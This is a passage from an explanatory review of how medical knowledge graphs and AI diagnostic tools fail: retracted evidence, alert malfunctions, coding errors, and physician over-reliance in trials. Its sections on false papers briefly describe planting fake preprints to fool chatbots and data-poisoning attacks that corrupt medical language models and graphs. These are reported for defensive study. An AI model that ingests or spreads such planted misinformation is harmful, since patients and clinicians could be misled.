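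Software can't reliably exclude papers that will later be retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers. Of those that cited one retracted paper, 0.27% were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. But 84% of the papers that were later retracted had cited no retracted work, so a filter based on such citations would have missed them.

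Asking a language model isn't a reliable way to identify retracted articles either. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The models classified 82 to 88% of them as not retracted.

Tools with access to current sources can fail too. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of nine free AI tools on the topics of 15 retracted articles. Each tool's overviews included 2 to 8 of the articles without a warning. ChatGPT 5 answered all five test questions correctly for 8 articles, while three tools designed for research did so for none. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test on 93 retracted stem cell papers, in which the number of answers based on retracted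 work ranged from 1 for DeepSeek to 74 for ChatGPT. Both tests used versions of the tools that are now old.

Looking up retractions directly should work better, because PubMed marks retracted papers in a machine-readable field. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) used this field to label more than 12,000 articles. MedKGent stores the PubMed IDs behind each triple, so a program could check them every night and flag triples that cite retracted papers. Zhang and colleagues do not describe such a check, and its benefit to a graph is inferred.

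Flagging a triple is easier than correcting its score. Suppose a paper gives a triple a score of 0.7, a second paper scores 0.9, and the merged score is 0.97. If a journal retracts the second paper, the remaining score should be

1 − (1 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.7

MedKGent keeps only the merged score, so editors would face the same obstacle as with the merged guideline weights in the hepatology example. Even if they had the second paper's own score, they could not always calculate the first paper's. If the second paper had scored 1, the formula would divide zero by zero.

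### False papers and AI-written evidence

Some false papers are deliberate. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then described the condition as real.

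*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts how the claim also reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, when three researchers cited the fake preprints as genuine. The journal later retracted their paper. A graph that excluded preprints could therefore still have taken in the claim. MedKGent might have dropped it because an invented disease has no standard code, but a code check would not catch false claims about real diseases. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could use AI-written text to corrupt medical graphs.

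False text can also affect the LLM that extracts the triples. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data produced harmful models. According to NYU Langone, checking such models' output against a knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Like FAITH, this check depends on the graph being correct.

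Honest use of AI can also cause problems. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines citations to nonexistent papers as large-scale evidence of LLM errors entering the scientific literature. In a case from September 2026, 25 of the 35 studies in a review of language models in healthcare matched no identifiable source, according to a notice in *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026). The notice doesn't say that AI produced them.

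These cases suggest a possible loop. A language model drafting a paper could repeat a false triple from a graph, and a researcher could publish the passage. MedKGent would then count the new paper as independent support and raise the triple's score. None of these sources measures how often this happens.

### Storing evidence for and against

A graph could store opposing findings instead of choosing between them. Danchev and colleagues used a scoring method that takes both sides into account. It first treats every level of support from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the number of papers for and against the claim. The score is the level that the true support has a 95% probability of exceeding.

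A claim with 16 papers in favour and none against scored 0.84, while one with a single paper in favour and ten against scored 0.03. By the same method, the three early papers on drug A would give a score of 0.47 instead of 0.982, and the refuting trial would lower it to 0.34. To count the trial, the software would first need a relation for "no effect". Editors would also have to give large trials more weight, because this method counts every paper equally. Kang and colleagues' scores for lifestyle advice already take study design into account.

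The robotic experiments provide some evidence for this approach. Claims with more opposing than supporting papers matched the experiments 29% less often than chance. But there were at most 77 such claims, and the confidence interval included matching more often than chance.

Using several extraction programs also helps catch errors. Bachman and colleagues found that agreement between programs was a better sign of accuracy than repeated extraction by a single program. Expert correction helps too. In *Re-curation and rational enrichment of knowledge graphs in Biological Expression Language* (2019), experts reviewed statements from an earlier version of INDRA and found about 36% correct. Their corrections raised this to about 75%, and the rest were unusable.

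MedKGent stores a single date for each claim, the date a paper last repeated it, so a review that cites an old study can make an outdated treatment look recent. The validity periods planned for the paediatric influenza graph could prevent this, but its developers have not reported testing whether the periods reduce errors.

Restoring an earlier version of the graph, called rollback, would help when editors discover a faulty source or a bad update. It would also remove every correct addition made since that version, so the software would have to process the later papers again. In MedKGent that could be expensive, because 50 runs on each of 10 million abstracts is about 500 million runs. If the developers stored the triples and scores from each abstract, they could rebuild the graph without repeating the extraction, though they would still need an LLM to settle any new conflicts. This estimate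 is based on MedKGent's design, as Zhang and colleagues don't describe a rollback procedure.

### Testing every new version

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, propose running automatic tests whenever a medical graph is changed and releasing the new version only if it passes, as software companies do with code. Their recommendations came out of a May 2025 meeting of 88 researchers and officials, organised under the US National Institutes of Health.

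Some of the tests would check the graph itself, for example by rejecting a triple that links the wrong types of concepts or by finding facts that contradict each other under rules the developers have written. Others would measure how well the graph performs a task, such as helping a language model retrieve correct facts. Wu and colleagues recommend different standards for different uses, because errors that are tolerable in a search tool would be dangerous in a diagnosis.

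They also propose comparing saved versions of the graph to detect drift. For example, the software would alert a curator if the meaning of a matched term changed between versions. The graph would record how each fact was extracted and what type of evidence supports it, and would mark conflicting findings. They suggest checking a graph's past predictions against later results.

INTERNIST-1's developers did this kind of testing less often, rerunning classic cases every two to three years. A modern team could run such cases after every update and add tests for treatments that trials have overturned, starting with the 396 medical reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues collected. The software would block the release if any overturned practice still appeared as a recommendation.

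This would catch the refuted treatment in the invented example only if someone had added drug A to the list. A false triple can also satisfy every rule about types and consistency, as "drug A, treat, disease B" does. Wu and colleagues report no trial of the full system, so its effect on error rates is unknown. They still expect experts to check triples that language models produce.

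## Decision support failures reported by hospitals

A graph that passes every test before release can still fail in use, because hospitals keep changing the software around it. The best-documented failures of this kind involve rule-based alerts, an older form of decision support in which an alert appears on a clinician's screen when a patient's record meets the conditions in a written rule. Diagnostic graphs and rule-based alerts depend on many of the same drug codes, drug classes and links between systems, and the people who change these often don't know which other software relies on them.

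### Four failures at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They could read the source code and interview the developers, which is rarely possible with commercial software.

The first failure involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them, but it did not fire for anyone who started the drug after the change. Those new patients would not have triggered the alert in their first year anyway,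 so the number of alerts stayed the same at first. The number then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

The second alert reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires. Someone added conditions on gender and smoking status to the rule, probably while meaning to edit a different one, and left the required values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the alert stopped. The alert resumed after someone removed the conditions. The hospital's manual change log recorded neither edit and the automatic log was faulty, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

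The third failure followed a software upgrade in which programmers had tidied the code that processes reminders. The change should have had no visible effect, but reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times each. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy included reminders for mammograms and cervical smears.

The fourth alert recommended an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to classify no drugs as antiplatelets. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin.

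| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | 3 years and 3 months | 9,774 alerts missing (29%) | By chance, when a researcher demonstrated the alert |
| Lead test | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers graphed the history of all 201 active alerts |
| All reminders | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
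| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once, but finding the cause took weeks |

The team estimated the effects by fitting a trend to each alert's normal periods, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts. The same alert can fire many times for one patient, so these figures are far higher than the number of patients affected.

### A correct fact with the wrong code

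The thyroid alert's medical content was correct throughout. A physician reviewing the rule in 2012 would have read that patients on amiodarone need a yearly thyroid test, and would have had good reason to approve it.

A knowledge graph could fail in the same way. The triple "amiodarone, requires monitoring with, thyroid test" is true, but the software can apply it only if it recognises amiodarone in the patient's record. If the graph codes amiodarone as 40 and the record codes it as 7099, the software treats the patient as not taking the drug. An audit would not reveal this, because the raters judge whether the named concepts are correctly related and don't run patients' records through the software.

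A broken code can also change which diagnosis ranks first. In the example graph from the first section, Addison's disease scored 2.33 and type 2 diabetes 2.0 for a patient with fatigue, loss of appetite and a metallic taste. If a hospital matches symptoms to the graph by code and someone changes the code for loss of appetite, the software no longer finds a node for that symptom and drops it. Addison's disease then scores 1.33 and type 2 diabetes 1.5, so the ranking reverses although all six triples are still true. The physician sees a plausible list with no sign that a symptom was dropped.

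Code changes can cause false alerts too. At one hospital, the laboratory began reporting a thyroid test as "TSH3" instead of "TSH". An alert that looked for the old code kept recommending the test for patients who had just had it.

### Drug classes and hierarchies

Terminologies arrange concepts in hierarchies, with specific concepts under broader ones, so a developer can write one rule for a whole class of drugs. This saves work when new drugs appear, but the rule depends on someone else's classification.

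*Smashing the strict hierarchy* (Wright, Wright and colleagues, 2018) collects three reports of errors involving carvedilol, a heart drug that blocks both alpha and beta receptors. In a strict hierarchy, each concept can have only one parent, so carvedilol may be placed in a class of "alpha/beta-blockers" outside the beta-blocker class. Software that searches for beta-blockers will then miss it.

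An incorrect alert harmed at least one patient, who had started the beta-blocker carvedilol in hospital after a heart attack. At discharge, the alert warned that the patient was not on a beta-blocker, and a junior doctor followed it and prescribed a second one, atenolol. The patient returned to the emergency department with a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure.

Many other drugs could cause the same problem. Of the drugs in use at Partners HealthCare, the network that includes the Brigham, 24% belonged to more than one class in the US Food and Drug Administration's system. In SNOMED CT, 39% of medication concepts had more than one parent class. That figure may overstate the risk, because SNOMED CT sometimes lists a drug under both its effect and its chemical family. It also omitted a class for carvedilol, which it listed as a beta-blocker but not as an alpha-blocker.

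ICD-10 has the same problem with diseases because it is a strict hierarchy. Its code for type 2 diabetes with retinopathy, a disease of the retina, is in the chapter on endocrine diseases, not the one on eye diseases. A graph that took its disease groups from ICD-10 chapters would leave this condition out of "eye disease".

Letting a concept have several parents in a hierarchy doesn't help if some of the links are wrong. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined the SNOMED CT hierarchies and concluded that they could not rely on the hierarchies in their own applications. If a hierarchy placed the foot inside the pelvis, as the title suggests, a search for pelvic disorders would also return foot injuries. Rector and colleagues called their work preliminary and thought systematic correction was practical. SNOMED CT has had many releases since, so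 their conclusion may not apply to the current version.

### Eye drops that count as heart drugs

A drug's effects also depend on the route by which the patient takes it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software handled the route wrongly. Most involved a value set, a list of codes that software treats as one group.

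Timolol is a beta-blocker that patients with glaucoma take as eye drops. Several organisations had included the drops in their value sets of beta-blockers, so their alerts failed to recommend a beta-blocker for heart patients whose only beta-blocker was the eye drops. In other cases, software counted a hair-loss treatment as a blood pressure drug, and recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine eye drops as if they were taking the drug to protect a transplanted organ.

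One value set became inaccurate without anyone editing it. It listed drugs that help people stop smoking, including varenicline, which was then available only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray was added to the value set automatically, so smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert to offer them treatment for smoking. One of the researchers found the error after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

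One organisation turned off duplicate-drug alerts for drugs given by different routes. This was sensible for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also removed the warning for patients taking one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection.

Knowledge graphs could easily inherit these errors. RxNorm assigns drug classes and uses to ingredients without regard to route, so a graph built from those links would have one timolol node for both the eye drops and the tablets. The triple "timolol, is a, beta-blocker" is true, and a physician would approve it. The error appears only when the software applies it to a patient with glaucoma.

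### Wrong identifiers across a national system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a much larger failure while moving its hospitals to a new record system from Oracle Health. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces the failure to incorrect drug identifiers. Hospitals on the new system send each drug's unique identifier to a shared database, and hospitals on the old system use these identifiers to check new prescriptions for interactions, duplicates and allergies. A coding error in the new system produced wrong identifiers for prescriptions that went through the mail-order pharmacy. Patients received the right drugs, but the old system could check their next prescriptions against the wrong drugs.

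The errors began in October 2020, and staff at a hospital on the old system discovered them on 31 March 2023, when they noticed an incorrect check. Oracle Health fixed the software a week later, but nobody corrected the identifiers already in the database. VA officials decided to wait until the affected prescriptions expired in April 2024. These prescriptions covered about 120,000 patients, of whom about 67,000 had also received prescriptions at hospitals on the old system. The VA did not know whether any of the patients had been harmed.

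*Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024), delivered to Congress, explains why testing missed the error. The tests focused on sending data from the new system to the shared database. Nobody checked that the data was accurate when hospitals on the old system used it.

The investigation also uncovered related faults, including missing prescriptions. One patient with adrenal insufficiency depended on prednisone, a steroid. The patient entered a rehabilitation programme at a site using the old system, where staff could not see the latest prescription, issued by a hospital on the new system. A pharmacist and a nurse practitioner each followed the normal process for reviewing the patient's drugs, but the record they had was incomplete and suggested that the prednisone course had ended months earlier. On the fifth day the patient began to behave unusually, and later went to an emergency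 room after finding the active prescription on a mobile phone.

### What other hospitals have reported

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software. They received 29 replies through a professional mailing list. Of these, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and 19 reported at least one a year. The officers could name several causes:

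- an upgrade of the record system (18 officers)
- changes to codes or data fields (18)
- accidentally turning a rule on or off (12)
- an upgrade of another clinical system (10)
- database corruption or another system fault (7)

Only two were very confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

The survey shows that hospitals other than the Brigham have had failures, but 93% is a poor estimate of how many. Even a random sample of 29 would give a Wilson interval of 78 to 98%. This sample was not random, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The figure could also be too low, because the officers could report only the failures they knew about.

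In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered 68 cases of alert malfunction from 14 US sites through interviews, an online form and analysis of alert records. They sorted the cases by what caused the fault, how it was found, when it began and what effect it had.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct design, but an error in building the rule | 14 |
| Error in the design itself | 11 |
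| New code or term, with no update to the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record system's software | 10 |
| Error in moving a rule between computer systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| Change in the values a code can have, such as pounds to kilograms | 6 |
| Failure of an external service | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

A physician who reviewed the medical content could have caught many of the 11 design errors, such as omitting one type of heparin from a rule meant to cover all types. Most of the other causes would not appear in a description of the rule. In one case from the "other" group, an engineer changed a shared list of codes for coronary artery disease to fix one rule and broke another that used the same list. Graph editors face the same risk, because many triples share each node.

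More recent reports describe similar causes. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) found eight malfunctions in one alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most of them caused by errors in designing or building the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) also attributes malfunctions to changes in clinical recommendations and hospital policy, which can make a previously correct rule wrong.

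### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

Users found 37 of the 68 faults in the 2018 collection. They are good at spotting false alerts, because an alert such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy is obviously wrong. Missing alerts are harder to notice, since a clinician has to remember what the alert was supposed to remind them of.

At one hospital, a fault cut off an external service's advice on whether imaging orders were appropriate. The resulting alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none for four days. Nobody complained, and automated monitoring detected the failure. At the Brigham, users reported both surges in alerts almost immediately, but the two alerts that failed to fire went undetected for years.

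In the 2018 collection, 33 cases involved alerts that fired when they shouldn't have and 18 involved alerts that failed to fire. Users were the main source of reports, so the real share of missing alerts is probably higher.

A diagnosis missing from a ranked list is similar to a missing alert. A physician can reject a wrong diagnosis on the list but has to think of a missing one without help.

### How common and how harmful the failures are

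Case collections cannot show how often alerts fail, because they don't count the alerts that worked. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring this in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*. They examined all 226 locally built alerts of one type at a hospital in Oregon over five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month). An expert looked at graphs of each alert's history and picked out 21 with unusual patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither staff nor users had known about, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained after investigation.

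At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year, or 3.8 if all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions too. The true rate could be higher still, because the method detects only faults that visibly change an alert's history. In the 2018 collection, 37 of the 68 cases had been faulty since launch, so their histories might have shown no change.

Harm is even harder to estimate. Wright and colleagues considered sorting the 68 cases by their effect on patients but had too little information. The 176,708 missing lead alerts can't be converted into a count of children who missed a test, because clinicians may have ordered the test without a reminder and often override alerts that do appear. Comparing the rate of lead testing before and during the failure would have been more informative, but the study reports only alert counts. The carvedilol and prednisone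 cases show that such faults can injure patients, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Much of this research also comes from one group. Adam Wright is an author of the Brigham study, the 2018 collection and the papers on carvedilol and medication routes. Some cases appear in more than one of these publications, so their totals can't be added together.

### Detecting failures

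The simplest way to monitor alerts is to count how often each one fires. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, a method from manufacturing that flags counts outside the normal range. For an alert that fires c times in an average week, the usual limits are

c ± 3√c

An alert that averages 100 firings a week has control limits of 70 and 130, so a week with no firings would clearly fall outside them. For an alert that averages 9, the limits are 0 and 18, so a week with no firings would not cross them. Kassakian and colleagues therefore added tests for patterns over time, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. With weekly counts, that test would take eight weeks to detect that the alert had stopped.

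The charts worked for 154 of the 226 alerts. The others, such as seasonal ones, had no stable average. Among the 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 alerts the expert had considered unusual, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 the expert had considered normal, so the expert had considered only 29% of the flagged alerts unusual. These figures measure agreement with one person's reading of the graphs rather than success in finding malfunctions. The team didn't investigate the 44, some of which may have been real faults.

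Slow failures require different methods. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six statistical models on four alerts with known faults. Five detected the faults in the lead alert and in a vaccination alert, and the sixth detected the gradual decline of the thyroid alert. A hospital would therefore need more than one model. Because the test covered only four alerts, it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would produce across hundreds.

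Hospitals can also run artificial patients through the software after each change or upgrade. Wright and colleagues recommend this for existing rules as well as new ones, and they recommend testing in the live system because rules can break when they are moved into it. Testing found only 5 of the 68 faults in the 2018 collection, but this figure understates the value of testing because the researchers had left out most faults that hospitals caught before launch.

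Test patients' records have to be kept up to date. A stored patient with amiodarone's old code would still have triggered the thyroid alert, so the test would have passed. To catch the fault, a tester would have had to prescribe the drug again through the live ordering screen. A graph team that reruns old cases after every update could miss faults for the same reason.

Counting outputs would be less useful for a diagnostic graph, which can produce a ranked list for every patient even when a code is broken. Its developers could instead list every code in recent patient records that matches no node. Amiodarone's new code would have appeared on that list the first time a clinician prescribed the drug under it, more than three years before the error was discovered by chance. The list would not catch an identifier that points to the wrong drug. To catch that error, testers could enter a prescription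 in one system and check that the same drug appears in the other, the step the VA's tests left out.

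## Experiments with physicians reviewing AI diagnoses

A wrong suggestion from a graph harms a patient only if someone acts on it, so the risk depends largely on whether the physician reading it notices the error. Researchers mostly study this with vignettes, written patient cases that clinicians judge in place of real patients. The researchers know the right diagnosis and sometimes add a wrong suggestion to see how many clinicians accept it.

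### DiagLink with 12 physicians

Zhou and colleagues tested DiagLink with 12 practising physicians and 12 volunteers who played patients. The cases came from sample material for a UK physicians' exam. Each volunteer acted out one case three times, for a different physician each time. Each physician saw three cases, one with each version of the software:

- With DiagLink, a chatbot takes the patient's history, and the physician then sees three suggested diagnoses and the evidence for them.
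- The delayed version is the same, but it hides the suggestions until the physician gives an explicit confirmation.
- With the comparison version, the physician questions the patient by text and can look up single concepts in the graph or ask an LLM for help. The graph and the LLM are the same ones that DiagLink uses.

| | Comparison version | DiagLink | Delayed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
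| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average time | 18.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

DiagLink saved nearly 11 minutes per case, but much of that probably came from the chatbot taking the history for physicians. With the comparison version, physicians used an average of 18.6 of the 20 minutes allowed, so some may have missed a diagnosis because they ran out of time. The study had no group without AI, so it measured the benefit of DiagLink's workflow and display, not the benefit of having a graph.

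Two medical experts rated the diagnoses and plans on seven questions without knowing which version each physician had used. DiagLink scored significantly higher than the comparison version on four of them. The study left out graph updates, so it provides no evidence on whether expert review of the graph improves diagnoses.

### Why 12 cases can't rule out anchoring

Zhou and colleagues tested whether DiagLink causes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They compared DiagLink with the delayed version using McNemar's test, found no significant difference (p = 1.00), and concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect.

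McNemar's test uses only the cases in which one version led to a correct diagnosis and the other to a wrong one. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. When all k of them favour the same version, the p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ

If anchoring had made five of the 12 diagnoses wrong and corrected none, the test would have given p = 0.063. Six such cases would have given p = 0.031, so six was the minimum needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual difference was one case, which gives p = 1.00 however many cases the two versions disagreed on.

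If showing the suggestions early turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 20% of cases and never helped, a study of 12 cases would detect this harm about 2% of the time. The improvement from 7 to 9 correct diagnoses is also uncertain, because the same test gives it a p-value of at least 0.5.

The number of correct diagnoses is only an indirect measure of anchoring, which does harm mainly when the AI's suggestion is wrong. One patient had lung scarring caused by the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. The patient had told the chatbot about taking an antibiotic every night but couldn't remember its name. DiagLink suggested three other lung diseases, and the physician gave the same three. Anchoring would produce this result, but a physician working alone might have listed the same diseases. Zhou and colleagues considered the outcome acceptable because DiagLink had also recommended a detailed scan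 and checking the antibiotic's name, which would have pointed to the right diagnosis.

The physicians rated their trust in each suggested diagnosis from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 81 for the 17 correct suggestions and 30 for the 19 incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trust followed accuracy. But the screen also displayed DiagLink's likelihood for each diagnosis, which averaged 67 for correct suggestions and 36 for incorrect ones, so the physicians may simply have trusted the diagnoses that DiagLink scored highly.

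### A small graph for a rare disease

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a University of West London study with ten clinicians, nine of whom had one to three years of experience. The researchers built a graph of 160 concepts and 252 links by hand. It covers pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare disorder in which the body resists the hormone that controls calcium, and epilepsy, a common misdiagnosis of the disorder. The clinicians typed questions, and GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answered them using facts from the graph.

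The clinicians worked through three cases without the tool and then the same three with it. In the first case, one clinician named the disorder unaided and seven named it with the tool. The second case was a variant with normal blood tests. With the tool, four clinicians identified the variant and two more named the disorder but not its subtype. The clinicians were also about 135 seconds faster with the tool for these two cases.

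As the paper acknowledges, much of these gains may have come from practice, since the clinicians had already seen each case once. The tool also covered only two diseases, which alone gave them a strong hint about the diagnosis.

In 20 uses on the first two cases, the tool never gave misleading information, and three times it gave no useful information. By the calculation for samples without errors, this result is compatible with an error rate of 14%. Because the clinicians saw no wrong answers, the study provides no evidence on whether they would have caught any.

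The researchers had tested the tool on ten questions before the clinicians used it. One answer was correct but had no support in the facts retrieved from the graph, although the prompt included an instruction to use only those facts. Another mixed correct information with errors. A clinician who assumes every answer comes from a hand-checked graph could easily trust such answers too much.

The graph did not cover the third case, severe malaria. Seven of the ten clinicians were highly confident and chose not to use the tool. Only four of the ten had diagnosed malaria, so at least three of the confident clinicians missed it, although the paper describes alternatives such as sepsis as reasonable. This tool could not have helped them, but the result shows a weakness in consulting software only when in doubt, because physicians who are confident in a wrong diagnosis won't consult it. Two clinicians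 became slightly more confident after using the tool on this case, even though it gave them no helpful information.

### The ALLIANCE trial

ALLIANCE, a randomised trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (August 2026), is much larger. It compared Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based tool with European certification as a medical device, with conventional ways of looking up a diagnosis. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway took part, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. All the physicians worked on three published cases of rare inflammatory diseases: Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. According to the trial's registration on Veeva, they could give up to three diagnoses per case, and the reviewers did not know which group each physician was in.

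| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before support | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after support | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three, after support | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures before support come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which also reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99 for a correct first diagnosis, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

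The trial doesn't prove that the two methods are equally accurate. Its percentages are consistent with groups of 42 and 40 physicians who each answered three cases, giving 126 and 120 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would run from 14 points worse with Prof. Valmed to 10 points better. The ten-point advantage in the three-diagnosis lists could also be due to chance (p = 0.291). With only three cases, a different choice of diseases could have changed the result.

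Used alone, Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. The physicians may have copied the tool, or the match may be a coincidence. In exploratory analyses, the team found substantial over-reliance on the tool, while under-reliance was uncommon.

After physicians used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. The physicians who searched conventionally were also overconfident. About two thirds of Prof. Valmed's users called it trustworthy, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it.

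Prof. Valmed's users may have saved time partly by checking less. In an earlier test, the tool took about 20 seconds to answer. If it was as fast in the trial, users spent only about 74 seconds on everything else, including typing the question and reading the answer.

A trial with medical students had the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone. They were also slower, taking 505 seconds per case compared with 287, and may have used the extra time to question the model's answers. The two trials differed in their participants and software, so comparing them can't show whether the extra time explains the different results.

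### How Prof. Valmed's sources are chosen

The manufacturer says that Prof. Valmed uses a curated proprietary database. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, list its contents as guidelines, documents from regulators, publications from medical societies, and clinical studies. They add that the tool's exact mechanism and the methods and results of its certification tests are not public.

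Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?* that the database contains about 2.5 million "validated" documents. They don't explain who validates the documents, how they do it, or how outdated ones are removed. Checking each document for one minute would take more than 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Physicians have therefore probably not checked each one, and "validated" may mean only that the documents come from approved publishers.

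Users can choose which of these sources the tool searches. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 60 cases with all sources selected. The tool often cited documents that appeared unrelated, many of them drug information sheets. Its first suggestion was correct in 23.3% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35.0% for OpenEvidence, another tool that retrieves medical literature. None of the differences between pairs of tools was statistically significant.

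Prof. Valmed did better on factual and treatment questions. Kirschner and colleagues gave it 130 questions based on US neurology guidelines and rated its answers correct for 76.2% of them, inaccurate for 14.6% and wrong for 6.9%. It refused to answer the rest.

None of these papers describes a knowledge graph inside Prof. Valmed, so ALLIANCE is evidence about clinician oversight of a tool that draws on selected documents, not about graph validation.

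### Planted errors in AI suggestions

In ALLIANCE and the DiagLink study, the AI made its own mistakes. Other researchers plant errors so that they can measure the effect directly.

Medical Xpress (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases, with and without an AI model. Half of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some predictions came from a model the team had deliberately biased.

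Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of help.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance more than the standard model improved it. Explanations showing what the model had relied on reduced the harm by about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and most of the harm remained.

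The AI in that experiment was an image classifier. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with an LLM and physicians recruited from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the design, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors.

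*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a newsletter article by a physician (Ashoo, 2026), reports that accuracy was 76% in the group whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors and 90% in the group whose advice was error-free. The share of wrong answers was thus more than twice as high, at 24% compared with 10%. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not affect the others, so the loss among those who consulted it was probably closer to 20 percentage points than 14. Some of this loss arose because the comparison group benefited from correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing clinicians' accuracy with AI to their own accuracy without it.

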